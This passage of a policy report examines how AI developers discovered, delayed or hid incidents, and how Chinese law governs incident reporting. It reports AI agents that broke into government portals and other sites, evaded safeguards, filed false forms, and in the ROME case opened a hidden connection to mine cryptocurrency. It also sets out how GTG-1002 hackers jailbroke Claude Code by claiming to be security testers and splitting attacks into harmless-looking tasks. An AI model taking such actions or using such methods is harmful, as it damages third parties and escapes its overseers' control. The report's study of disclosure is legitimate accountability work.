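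If the employees are right, OpenAI chose not to tell the public. Concealment, as defined here, also requires that the company kept the incident from an authority, and the evidence for that is mixed. On 7 September the European Commission confirmed receiving a report from OpenAI about the wiki, but would not disclose the date it arrived. If it arrived in August, OpenAI told a regulator before the researchers exposed the incident, but if it arrived on 5 September, OpenAI told the Commission only after the story was out.

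OpenAI's dealings with Congress look worse. Representative Pat Ryan said that he and Representative Greg Casar asked OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack whether it knew of similar cases, and that it refused to answer. Casar's office (2026) said that OpenAI replied on 31 August to a letter of 10 August, and called the response "insufficient". If Ryan meant this exchange, OpenAI declined to answer a direct question from two members of Congress about four days before the researchers published.

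OpenAI probably concealed the wiki activity from Congress if the employees' account is accurate. However, a letter from two members is not a legal demand, and OpenAI could argue that a message board on an open wiki was nothing like the attack on Hugging Face. On 28 July it told the public that it had found no other activity as severe or as large, which could be literally true and still leave out the wiki. OpenAI's internal messages about the wiki and the Commission's date of receipt would resolve most of the uncertainty.

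### Cases with too few dates

On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had used two SEC websites and Census Bureau data in unexpected ways. Huamani and Burke's *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (2026) reports that OpenAI found no access to non-public SEC information and no changes to SEC systems. According to Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026), OpenAI did not consider any of the actions breaches.

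That may be narrowly right, since the data was public. But some agents tried to get past protections on the sites they visited, and agents republished SEC data on another site, which OpenAI had not intended. These details come from Gândul's *Agenții AI ai OpenAI au scăpat de sub control*, a Romanian article relaying the BBC.

Transluce, an outside group, reported a more serious attempt in which agents apparently from OpenAI tried a crude hack on the website of the Education Department's civil rights office and failed. The department found no effect on its site or databases. Transluce also found suspicious activity aimed at the Justice and Commerce departments and at sites in five states, though it could not clearly attribute all of it to OpenAI.

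In *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website*, DiMolfetta (2026) reports that former officials had warned in August that autonomous agents might intrude on government systems. The warning apparently came too late to help much.

OpenAI had notified "dozens" of organisations by 25 September, including governments and universities. No public account shows when its agents visited these American sites, when OpenAI found out, or when it told each agency. Without those dates, it is impossible to tell whether OpenAI failed to detect the visits or delayed reporting them. Transluce told OpenAI about some of its findings, which suggests that OpenAI had missed at least part of the activity.

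OpenAI also identified at least 53 incidents in which an agent took an image from a ChatGPT user's activity and transferred it elsewhere. The users had agreed to let OpenAI train models on their data, but OpenAI conceded that this did not justify the transfers. If any of those users were in Europe, the transfers might count as personal data breaches under the GDPR, which has a 72-hour deadline for notifying regulators. OpenAI says the transfers happened before it introduced extra safeguards for training data, which is too vague to show whether it met any deadline.

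Even less is known about the Google and Meta cases. Metz, Stone and Bleiberg, in *OpenAI's models accessed US govt websites including US census and SEC data*, list both companies among the developers whose models have hacked other systems. There is no date for the event in Meta's case. Google's happened during a test of its Gemini model in May, and the company confirmed it about four months later, in September, after press reports. Google may have discovered the event in May, which would make this a long delay, and perhaps concealment if the company decided to keep it from an authority, or it may have discovered the event only in September, which would make this late detection.

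### Logs, checks and missing standards

OpenAI and Anthropic have mostly given practical reasons for their delays. On 25 September Altman wrote that OpenAI had not worked as fast as it would like. It had to find information in huge activity logs and then work with the organisations affected, and it was prioritising by severity. OpenAI expects its review to take months.

The dated cases allow a rough check:

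| Case | From event to discovery | From discovery to telling the victim |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 8 days | 1 day |
| OpenAI: Medicare portal | At most 54 days | At least 29 days |
| Anthropic: earliest of the three organisations | 85 to 114 days | 3 days |
| Anthropic: Philadelphia police tip | 72 days | 9 days |
| Anthropic: visa forms of August 2025 | About 13 months | About 8 to 17 days |

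In every case with known dates, the developer probably took longer to find the event than to report it. The volume of logs is a good explanation for the slow discovery, but a weaker one for the delay in the Medicare notification, because OpenAI had already found the break-in and written it up by 12 August. The severity ranking could explain that delay, since the portal held harmless data, but a ranking based on the data would not reflect Australia's main concern, which was that the agent had got in at all.

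OpenAI also wanted to finish investigating before it wrote to Australia. However, Anthropic told its victims within three days and corrected its interpretation later. OpenAI took 29 days, and its email still did not mention the credentials.

After the wiki story broke, OpenAI gave another explanation, that the industry had no standard for disclosing incidents in which models behave in unintended ways, and promised to publish one. It could also fairly say that no American law required a report. But even without a standard, OpenAI could have known that a German website's owners, or a congressman who had asked, might want to be told.

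The companies found five of the ten cases in the table themselves, which is the best evidence in their favour. Australia, the Philadelphia police and the two organisations Anthropic first reached had not noticed the incidents, so the companies could probably have stayed silent for some time. Anthropic also asked other developers to search their own records, which made further embarrassing discoveries more likely.

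However, CNA reports that some breakouts came to light only after independent researchers found them. OpenAI expanded its review after the attack on Hugging Face, which Hugging Face had noticed, and Anthropic began its own review two days after OpenAI's announcement. These searches uncovered the Medicare break-in, the visa forms and the false tip. If Hugging Face had also missed the attack, these cases might have stayed unnoticed in the logs for much longer.

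The table is also a small and unusual sample. In September, OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop*. Anews' *Global AI companies investigating tens of thousands of security incidents* (2026) reports that many had not become public and that sources said the total could grow.

The tens of thousands of incidents include failed attempts to get past safeguards and tests in which researchers were trying to make the models misbehave, so they are not all concealed break-ins. Most had caused no known harm. Nobody outside the companies can yet tell how many belong in a table like the one above.

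OpenAI gives each affected organisation the facts and lets it decide whether and when to make the incident public. Several have asked for confidentiality. Anthropic also withheld names at the request of some affected parties. A government may therefore hear nothing about an incident because the affected organisation has not made it public, even if the developer has told that organisation everything.

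### The official inquiries

Several inquiries have asked for the internal records that could distinguish delay from concealment. On 4 August, State attorneys general (2026) demanded from OpenAI all materials about its "discovery or awareness" of the Hugging Face intrusion and about its internal review. Dated messages from OpenAI's staff in June and early July would show whether anyone above the on-call team understood the warning signs.

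Two senators wrote to Altman on 9 September. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cited new evidence that the agents' efforts to evade safeguards, including their takeover of public websites, were more "sprawling and significant" than OpenAI had disclosed. Senator Josh Hawley, whose Republican-led subcommittee opened an investigation, called it "reckless" that OpenAI had continued testing after detecting rogue behaviour. He sent 16 questions and asked for answers and documents by 1 October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*. He also complained that the company had redacted many important details.

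An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency is conducting a wider inquiry into OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. In Australia, a government taskforce is considering whether anyone committed a criminal offence in the Medicare break-in.

The outside review that OpenAI arranged was much narrower. OpenAI brought in two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to examine the Hugging Face attack. They had a few days at OpenAI's offices. Nolan reports that the terms of their review covered roughly the week of the breach and left out a separate compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure that continued afterwards.

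David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told her that such groups have access "entirely at OpenAI's discretion" and want to keep it. This is a reason to be cautious about drawing conclusions from what the reviewers didn't find. Investigators who can demand the records would need to establish who knew what before 11 July.

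## Stolen secrets, misuse and dangerous users, and who was told

Some AI incidents begin with a person, such as a hacker who steals a developer's secrets or a customer who uses its model to plan an attack. These incidents ought to be easier for the company to report, because it can present itself as the victim or as the one who stopped the culprit.

### The 2023 intrusion at OpenAI

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details about the design of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. Executives told the staff at an all-hands meeting that April and told the board, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI’s Internal AI Details Stolen in 2023 Breach, NYT Reports* (2024). They did not tell the FBI or any other law enforcement agency. The public found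 out from the New York Times in July 2024, about 15 months after the staff did.

The Times relied on two anonymous sources. Its article, republished by The Star as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), reports that the executives decided not to tell the public because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also saw no threat to national security, because they knew of no link between the theft and a foreign government and believed the hacker was a private individual.

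The first reason resembles the test in breach-notification laws. The second is weaker, because a company can seldom find out on its own whom a hacker works for or who will buy the stolen information. The FBI might have been able to check. If the executives had guessed wrong, the US government would not have known there was anything to investigate.

After the breach, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who managed safety work at OpenAI, wrote to the board that the company was doing too little to stop China and other adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI fired him in 2024. He said the firing was politically motivated, but OpenAI said it was unrelated to the concerns he had raised.

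If the Times' sources are right, OpenAI's leaders knew about the theft, considered whether it mattered to national security and kept it from the authorities. That is closer to concealment than anything in the Medicare case. However, the theft may not have been an AI incident, since the hacker took discussions of designs and not a working model. The risk also looked smaller then. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told the Times in 2024 that the theft of her company's latest technology would probably not do great harm.

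The secret lasted more than a year even though the executives had shared it with the staff. Governments therefore can't rely on leaks for an early warning, although companies can't count on keeping such a secret forever.

### Access to a restricted model

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with such strong hacking skills that the company let only selected organisations use it. A small group in a private online chat guessed the model's web address the same day, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the group also used information about Anthropic's practices that other hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training company.

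The group had used Mythos continuously since then, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access when Bloomberg published the story. Anthropic said it was "investigating a report claiming unauthorized access". That wording suggests but doesn't prove that the company first heard of the problem from journalists, which would make this a failure of detection. It is unclear whether Anthropic told any authority.

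Anthropic could cut off these users, but not a thief who had copied the model's weights. No theft of a leading developer's weights appears to have become public in 2026. This is only mildly reassuring, because the American state laws do not require developers to report such a theft until somebody is hurt.

### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that hackers were using its coding tool, Claude Code, to break into organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company labelled GTG-1002. The hackers told Claude they worked for security firms testing their clients' defences. They also split the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. Claude did 80 to 90% of the work. The hackers targeted about 30 organisations, including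 government agencies, and broke into a handful.

Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's research on dangerous capabilities, testified that the company detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed attack (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned the accounts, notified affected organisations "as appropriate" and coordinated with authorities. It told the public on 13 November, about two months after detecting the campaign.

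Anthropic did not name the authorities or say when it first contacted them. On 2 December, US senators Hassan and Ernst (2025) asked the National Cyber Director when the company had notified his office or an agency it works with. Two weeks later, a congressman asked Graham how much of such misuse the Department of Homeland Security and CISA could see. Graham said he wasn't familiar with that. Another member wanted to thank the part of the department that had worked with Anthropic, but Graham could not identify it. Graham runs a research team and may not deal with those officials, so his answers don't show that Anthropic failed to tell them. But three months after the detection, members of the committee that oversees CISA still did not know what CISA had been able to see.

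Several of the affected governments were foreign. Graham's written statement describes the targets as systems belonging to "foreign governments and global companies". Anthropic did not say in its report whether it warned those governments itself or left this to American officials, so readers cannot tell from the report whether those officials passed the information on.

Outside experts complained about other omissions. According to CyberScoop, the security researcher Kevin Beaumont pointed out that the report contained no indicators of compromise. These are technical traces, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, that other organisations can look for in their own logs. A consultant quoted by The Stack called the report "90% Flex 10% Value". SC Media noted that Anthropic had not explained how it traced the hackers to China, and that no government intelligence agency had publicly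 confirmed the link.

Graham testified that Anthropic did share indicators privately with partners, including other developers. One reason to share them privately is that publishing them would show the hackers what to change. But an organisation that didn't receive them, such as a small country's health ministry, would have learned that such attacks were possible without getting a way to check whether it had suffered one.

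### Reports that help the company

The GTG-1002 report was one of a series. Anthropic had published a general report on misuse in August 2025 and published another in September 2026. A catalogue of malware research links the September 2026 report to 37 numbered threat groups. OpenAI also regularly publishes reports on people it has caught misusing its models. In 2026 Anthropic accused rivals of copying its models. A rival can do this through distillation, which means collecting a model's answers in bulk and training another model on them.

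These publications are useful, but in NIST's terms they are information sharing rather than incident reporting. The company decides which cases to include, how much to explain and when to publish.

Disclosing that it has caught a spy can also benefit a company. D, the cost of disclosing, may then be negative, because the story shows customers that the company's security team is alert and its model is powerful. The story can also help the company politically. At the December hearing, Graham described the espionage campaign and then argued for keeping advanced chips out of China, a policy that would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. He may well be right about the chips, but a company has an extra reason to publish an incident that supports a policy it wants.

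### The Tumbler Ridge account

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT user in British Columbia who had described scenes of gun violence. About a dozen employees debated whether to call the police, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI*. Some wanted to, but OpenAI's leaders decided against it and only banned the account. On 10 February 2026 the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge and then herself.

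OpenAI's threshold for telling the police was "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", as The Independent's *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago* reports. The company said it had found no credible or imminent planning. The reporting chain had otherwise worked. Software flagged the messages, reviewers read them, and the matter reached people who could decide whether to tell the police. They did not do so because they judged that the case fell below the threshold.

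After the shooting, OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). British Columbia says, in a report by SeekYourSounds, that OpenAI also met provincial officials the day after the shooting, in a meeting that was already scheduled, and did not mention the account. Altman's later meeting with Marles in Australia was similar. In both cases, OpenAI's representatives may not have known the undisclosed information.

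Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI's leaders to Ottawa on 24 February and came away disappointed that they had offered no "concrete changes", according to BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure*. The justice minister threatened legislation. Two days later, O’Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to the government with a list of changes:

- OpenAI may now refer a user who has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack.
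- Mental health and behavioural experts help assess difficult cases.
- OpenAI will set up direct contacts with Canadian police.
- It will try harder to catch banned users who come back. The shooter had opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public.

O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June. She wrote that the company had begun refining those criteria with experts "several months ago", so at least part of the change probably came before the shooting. She did not say whether OpenAI had rechecked its old bans against the new criteria, which might have identified this account in time.

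The dispute has since moved to the courts. British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September 2026, and its attorney general said the company had refused to share the shooter's chat history (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, 2026). The province also alleges that OpenAI never delivered the reforms it promised (Tech Times UK, *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*, 2026). Separately, OpenAI is challenging an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents about the shooting (paNOW, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026).

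Openly contesting a demand is not concealment, because the authority knows what it is asking for. But the challenge does keep the province from checking whether the June decision was reasonable.

### The case against telling the police more often

OpenAI has said it weighs the risk of violence against users' privacy and the distress of involving the police unnecessarily, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI employees warned about Canada shooting suspect months ago*. In *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, the law firm Edelson, a critic of the company, reports OpenAI's concern about officers arriving unannounced at a young person's home.

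The numbers make this a serious argument. Suppose 200 million people use a chatbot and 20 of them are planning a killing. A filter that catches 18 of them and wrongly flags one harmless user in 10,000 would lead the company to report about 20,000 harmless people to the police, more than 1,000 for each real threat. Many would be novelists, or teenagers with dark thoughts. Some might stop confiding in anyone, and a police visit to a person in a mental health crisis can itself cause harm. A company that operates worldwide also has to consider what some governments would do with a steady supply of their citizens' private conversations.

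But OpenAI could have reported this user without making 20,000 referrals. Its reviewers had already narrowed the flagged accounts to one that about a dozen employees thought worth debating. OpenAI also could not see that police had visited the user's home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed firearms. Messages that did not look like a credible threat to an OpenAI reviewer might have looked different to an officer who knew about the guns.

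A referral might still have changed nothing, because the police already had reasons to worry. The best argument for the new criteria is that a company can't judge how credible a threat is from chat logs alone. That supports referring a few more of the cases that human reviewers find alarming, but not everything a filter flags.

### Do companies report sooner when they look good?

These incidents suggest the hypothesis that developers report sooner when they are the victim or the defender than when the failure is their own. The table compares three of these incidents with three in which a developer's own models broke into other people's systems.

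| Case | Company's role | From knowing to telling an authority | From knowing to the public learning of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: 2023 intrusion | Victim | Never, according to the Times | At least 15 months, through the press |
| Anthropic: GTG-1002 | Defender, after its safeguards failed | Within about 10 days | About 2 months |
| OpenAI: Tumbler Ridge | Knew of a dangerous user | About 8 months | About 8 months, through the press |
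| OpenAI: Hugging Face | Own failure | Unclear; the victim had already told the police | 2 days |
| Anthropic: three organisations | Own failure | None named | 6 days |
| OpenAI: Medicare portal | Own failure | At least 29 days | At least 43 days, through Australia |

The hypothesis doesn't hold in this form. OpenAI told no authority when it was the victim in 2023, while both companies publicly reported serious failures of their own within days in July 2026.

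A better explanation is that developers may disclose quickly when the story makes them look good or when outsiders already have much of the evidence. Anthropic's account of GTG-1002 reflected well on its security team. Hugging Face had already gone to the police by the time OpenAI came forward, and OpenAI's announcement then led Anthropic to search its own records. OpenAI said nothing about an embarrassing theft in 2023 that almost nobody outside the company knew about.

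That version fits partly because it was built from these cases. There are only six, from two companies, and only one made the company involved look good. The industry's habits also changed between 2023 and 2026, which could explain the difference by itself. The table omits any incident that a company has kept secret.

Some evidence counts against the hypothesis. Anthropic told the State Department about the false visa applications within about 17 days of finding them, although the department had not processed them and the story was embarrassing. Several more reports like that, about failures no outsider was likely to discover, would refute the hypothesis. A regulator could test it by taking every incident in a developer's internal records for one year, sorting the incidents by who was at fault before looking at the dates, and comparing how long the developer took to notify the government.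 If incidents of similar severity took equally long to report regardless of who was at fault, the hypothesis would be wrong.

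## How Chinese AI companies report to the party-state

A Chinese company that suffers a serious cybersecurity incident must report it to the authorities within four hours, or within one hour if it affects critical infrastructure. New York and Illinois will give frontier developers 72 hours. However, the Chinese deadlines come from rules about networks and data, and many control incidents would fall outside those rules.

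### Who receives what

"Party-state" means the Communist Party and the government together, since the Party directs government agencies and sometimes shares offices with them. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main internet regulator, is also the office of a Party commission. Under the Cybersecurity Law, translated in CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), the CAC coordinates the other agencies. The police handle suspected crimes, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) collects reports of product flaws. Regulators of particular industries can add their own requirements.

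The shortest deadlines come from measures on incident reporting that took effect on 1 November 2025. A CAC official explained them in Huanqiu's *《国家网络安全事件报告管理办法》答记者问* (2025), a question-and-answer article:

| Where the incident happens | First recipient | Deadline | Deadline for passing on the most serious reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical infrastructure | The agency protecting that sector, and the police | 1 hour | 30 minutes, to the national CAC and police ministry |
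| Central Party or government bodies | The body's own cyberspace office | 2 hours | 1 hour, to the national CAC |
| Any other network operator, including most AI companies | The provincial cyberspace office | 4 hours | 1 hour, to the national CAC |

The last column gives the deadline for passing information on within the government. Services Australia had no such deadline in the Medicare case and took five days to tell the national cyber intelligence agency.

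The company's deadline runs from when it becomes aware of the incident, according to DLA Piper's *China* (2025). It doesn't need to know the cause by then, and its first report can be limited to basic facts such as which systems were affected, what harm was done and how the company has responded. China Law Library's *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures*, a rough translation, gives companies 24 hours to send the rest, while the official form allows 72. OpenAI waited for a complete account before reporting to Australia, which neither version would allow.

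### Which incidents are serious enough

The measures divide incidents into four grades. AnJie Broad Law Firm's *China's New Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* (2025) lists the thresholds for the top three, of which these are examples:

| | Relatively major | Major | Particularly major |
|---|---|---|---|
| People whose personal data leaks | 1 million | 10 million | 100 million |
| Direct economic loss | RMB 5 million ($0.7 million) | RMB 20 million ($2.9 million) | RMB 100 million ($14.7 million) |
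| Failure of critical infrastructure | 10 minutes | 1 hour | 6 hours |
| People who lose utilities or transport | 100,000 | 1 million | 10 million |

Incidents below the top three grades are "general" incidents, and lawyers disagree about whether companies have to report them. Latham & Watkins' *China's CAC Announces New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures* says they do. Mayer Brown's *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come into Effect* (2025) says companies only have to report the top three grades. The China Law Library translation supports Mayer Brown's reading, because it tells companies to grade an incident first and report it if it falls into one of those three. The official reporting website also offers only three grades. AnJie Broad still suggests that cautious companies may want to report general incidents.

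If Mayer Brown is right, whether the government learns of an incident depends on the company's own estimate of how many people it affected. A company whose engineers estimate that a leak affected 990,000 people may not have to report it, but a slightly higher estimate would require the company to notify the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) within four hours.

### Fines for silence

The measures list late reports, omissions, false reports and concealment as separate failures. If any of them leads to major harm, the company faces a heavier penalty under existing law. In Chinese law, a "heavier" penalty generally means one towards the top of the range, so concealment doesn't raise the maximum.

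The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, increased the fines, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026). Officials can now fine a company that fails to report an incident RMB 10,000 to 50,000 (about $1,500 to $7,400) at the first step. Before the amendment, they could only issue a warning and order the company to correct the problem at that step, CMS notes. If the consequences are exceptionally severe, the fine can reach RMB 10 million (about $1.5 million), and responsible managers can be fined up to RMB 1 million.

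The company's maximum fine is therefore close to California's $1 million, and both are probably too small to persuade a large developer to report. If the incident also violates the personal data law, the maximum rises to RMB 50 million or 5% of annual revenue, whichever is more.

Companies face heavier penalties for failing to report banned content, such as calls to overthrow the state, than for failing to report an incident. The first fine can be RMB 500,000, ten times the maximum first fine for an unreported incident. In serious cases officials can also suspend the business or revoke its licence, which the article on incident reporting doesn't allow. China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, similarly require a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating it, correct the model and report the matter to the authorities. The provider must also report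 users who use the service for illegal activities. Chinese developers therefore have a stronger legal reason to monitor for banned content than for agents that leave their test environment.

Officials can reduce or waive the penalty for a company that took reasonable precautions, limited the damage and reported on time, but the company can't be sure of getting this relief.

### A model that misbehaves in internal tests

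Suppose a Chinese developer's agent escapes its test environment and reads files elsewhere on the company's network before an engineer shuts it down. The incident measures cover harm caused by software defects as well as by hackers, so they could apply even though nobody attacked the company. But the harm must also negatively affect the country, society or the economy. An incident involving a few files that never left the company would be unlikely to qualify, and if it did, it would be "general" at most.

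The Cybersecurity Law separately requires providers to report "security defects, vulnerabilities, or other risks" in their products and services. An agent's tendency to escape could well count as an "other risk" once the company has released the agent, but before then the company can argue that the model is not yet a product. The generative AI measures don't cover this case either, because they exclude developers who aren't offering a service to the public in China.

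A different rule might apply if the agent took somebody's data. MIIT's *工业和信息化领域数据安全事件应急预案（试行）*, an emergency plan for data security incidents in industry and technology, covers cases where someone illegally obtains or uses data and this harms even one organisation's lawful interests. The article on AI in the amended Cybersecurity Law only commits the state to strengthening risk monitoring and security supervision, and doesn't require companies to report anything.

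On the most natural reading, the developer could lawfully stay silent about the escape, as it could under the American state laws. It could probably also stay silent if its agent broke into a foreign government's portal, as OpenAI's did, because the Cybersecurity Law mainly covers networks inside China and the measures appear to cover only harm to China's own society and economy. The Chinese government might therefore have nothing to pass on to the affected government.

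Chinese officials collect information about flaws in AI products that people already use. In April 2026, a state vulnerability database reported a surge in AI-related flaws over ten days, according to Trivium China's *China's vulnerability database flags surge in AI security flaws* (2026). Flaws in the AI agent software OpenClaw remained a concern.

### Alibaba Cloud and the Log4j flaw

Since September 2021, companies have had to report security vulnerabilities in their own products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) within two days. That December, MIIT disciplined Alibaba Cloud, China's largest cloud company, over a flaw in another organization's product.

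The flaw was in Log4j, a free program that records what software does. Developers had built it into thousands of other programs. An Alibaba Cloud engineer reported the flaw on 24 November to the Apache Software Foundation, the American non-profit that supports Log4j. MIIT heard about it from a third party 15 days later, on 9 December, according to ZDNet's *Chinese regulators suspend Alibaba Cloud over failure to report Log4j vulnerability*.

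MIIT suspended Alibaba Cloud for six months from a partnership for sharing information about cyber threats. Alibaba Cloud said its engineer had followed industry norms and that it had not at first realised how severe the flaw was. SCMP's *Apache Log4j bug* notes that the new rule only "encourages" companies to report flaws in other people's products, so Alibaba Cloud had probably not broken the two-day rule unless the flaw also counted as one in its own products.

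Membership of the partnership was a sign of official recognition, so losing it was embarrassing even without a fine. *Alibaba Cloud suspended from security platform for failing to report software glitch*, an article in the state-run Global Times, cited experts who called the suspension a warning to other technology companies. Alibaba Cloud had hardly hidden the flaw, since it had told the people who could fix it, but it got into trouble because its own government learned of it after they did. The lesson for other companies was to tell MIIT no later than the foreign maintainer, whether or not the rule strictly required it.

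If Alibaba Cloud had met a two-day deadline, MIIT would have known about the flaw by 26 November, 13 days earlier than it did and while Apache was still working on a repair. In its *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), the US government's Cyber Safety Review Board worried that reports to MIIT could give China early access to serious flaws that attackers could exploit. It also feared that the reported punishment of Alibaba Cloud would deter Chinese researchers from warning foreign maintainers. The board asked China about the punishment, but China's statement on behalf of MIIT did not answer. The Log4j case doesn't show whether China has used such reports for hacking.

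### Why reports go up but not out

The 2021 rule allows someone who finds an undisclosed flaw to tell the product's provider, even if the provider is foreign. *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (Duan and Xie, 2021) states that the rule forbids telling any other organisation or person overseas. A researcher in Shanghai who found a dangerous flaw in an American AI model could therefore warn its developer, but not the US cybersecurity agency or Britain's AI Security Institute.

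Article 36 of China's Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, bars organisations in China from giving data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. Companies that violate it face fines of up to RMB 5 million if the consequences are serious. The law defines "data" as any electronic or other record of information, so the article could easily cover the logs of an AI agent that broke into a foreign computer.

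It is less clear whether Article 36 covers a voluntary warning to a foreign agency that doesn't enforce the law. If an agent from a Chinese company had entered the Medicare portal, the company could argue that Services Australia was only the owner of a website. The company's lawyers would probably still advise it to ask Beijing first, because Services Australia could pass the logs to a law enforcement agency.

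Under the state secrets law, an executive who warns a foreign government about an incident before asking Chinese officials could also later be accused of leaking. Officials decide what counts as a secret, and a company that has just discovered a serious incident may not know how they will classify it. Incidents that involve state secrets follow a separate reporting procedure.

Companies that warn the public about intrusions or vulnerabilities must follow national rules on publishing such information. If they don't, officials can fine them up to RMB 1 million in serious cases and suspend their business. An unauthorised public warning can therefore bring a heavier penalty than failing to report an ordinary incident, which can't lead to a suspension under the incident-reporting article.

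These rules mainly prevent a company from sharing a report abroad on its own. The government can still share one, for example through the incident channel that China and the United States announced in September 2026.

### Two Chinese AI incidents

In January 2025 the security company Wiz found that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, had left a database open on the internet without a password. It contained more than a million lines of logs, including users' chats and secret keys to DeepSeek's software. DeepSeek closed the database after Wiz reported the problem to the company, and Wiz published its findings on 29 January.

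DeepSeek seems not to have noticed the exposure until an outsider pointed it out. It is not publicly known whether DeepSeek then told the CAC, or whether anyone besides Wiz had copied the data. The Cybersecurity Law already required companies to report incidents, but the four-hour deadline did not exist yet. Even under the current measures, whether that deadline applied might depend on how many people the logs concerned, since a million lines could come from far fewer than a million users.

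The other case was a control incident, which researchers linked to Alibaba described in a paper first released in December 2025. While they were training an agent called ROME, Alibaba Cloud's firewall raised alarms about traffic from the training servers. The team at first suspected an ordinary security problem, but then found that the agent, without being told to, had opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and used the company's processors to mine cryptocurrency.

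Cryptocurrency mining uses the company's computing power but may do little damage. If the agent had used 100 processors worth $2 an hour each, the loss would have taken about five months to reach the RMB 5 million reporting threshold. The researchers may therefore have had no duty to report the incident, and no public account shows whether they did.

The ROME case also shows that information about AI failures can get out of China. The researchers described an embarrassing failure in an English-language paper that any foreign official could read. This was information sharing rather than incident reporting, but Alibaba apparently did not consider the events too sensitive to publish.

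### How much room there is to hide

Chinese companies may still be able to hide incidents from the state, but several rules could make this harder. The Party's constitution calls for a Party organisation in any company with at least three Party members, which may give officials another source of information. The Cybersecurity Law requires companies to keep network logs for at least six months, and anyone can report a threat to cybersecurity, with legal protection for their identity. The incident measures require companies to have their security and maintenance contractors notify them of incidents, so more people know about each one.

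Fang's *迈入“智能时代”新阶段 看网络安全法的变与不变* stresses the tougher penalties in the amended Cybersecurity Law, noting that it raises the maximum fine for operators of critical infrastructure tenfold and adds large data leaks as a new violation. Zhao Peng, a law professor quoted in Jin's (2026) newspaper article on the amendment, *促进人工智能健康发展 新修改的网络安全法本月起施行*, takes a more balanced view, saying that the state should encourage innovation while helping it fit smoothly into society. Both describe what the law is for, which is weak evidence of what companies do.

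Companies also have strong reasons to hide an incident. A report may bring an inspection, and a company that depends on official goodwill for licences and contracts has much more to lose than the fine. The provincial cyberspace office that receives the report may not welcome it either, if its superiors will ask why the incident happened in its province. The measures also hold officials accountable for reporting failures, which suggests that the drafters did not assume officials would cooperate.

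Research on industrial safety shows this worry is realistic. China has set provinces annual ceilings for accidental deaths and judged officials partly by whether they stayed below them. In 2017 the economists Raymond Fisman and Yongxiang Wang found that reported deaths fell just below the ceilings unusually often, which suggested officials were manipulating the numbers. The incident measures create similar cut-offs at a million people or RMB 5 million, and the company makes the first estimate.

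A company would probably find it difficult to hide an incident that cuts off a city's electricity or leaks data that customers can find online, because too many people would notice. An agent's escape during training is much easier to hide, since a few engineers may be the only witnesses and the company can grade it as minor. Close Party supervision would help only if someone present understood what the agent had done and thought officials would want to know.

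## Regulators that protect their own country's companies

Chinese law restricts what a company may tell foreigners about an incident. Regulators in the United States and Germany have also left foreigners poorly informed about dangerous or dishonest companies, usually when no law required silence. The companies were often national champions, whose success the home government treats as a national interest.

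A regulator may protect such a company because the regulator depends on its expertise. A Boeing employee who acted for the FAA agreed to let Boeing postpone the repair of a broken cockpit alert on the 737 MAX until 2020, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report*. Officials who rely on the company both for the facts and for help interpreting them will tend to see the danger as the company does.

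Some regulators also have a duty to promote the industry they oversee. Congress gave the FAA both jobs and removed the promotional one only in 1996, after a ValuJet crash in Florida killed 110 people.

A regulator that approved a product shares the blame if the product turns out to be dangerous. After the first 737 MAX crash, the FAA office that oversaw Boeing reviewed the approval of MCAS, the flight-control software involved, so it was partly judging its own work. Its February 2019 draft found no violation by Boeing, a finding that may have been correct under the rules.

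Ministers can put pressure on officials, especially when the company employs many voters. A minister may not need to give an order if the officials already know what the minister wants.

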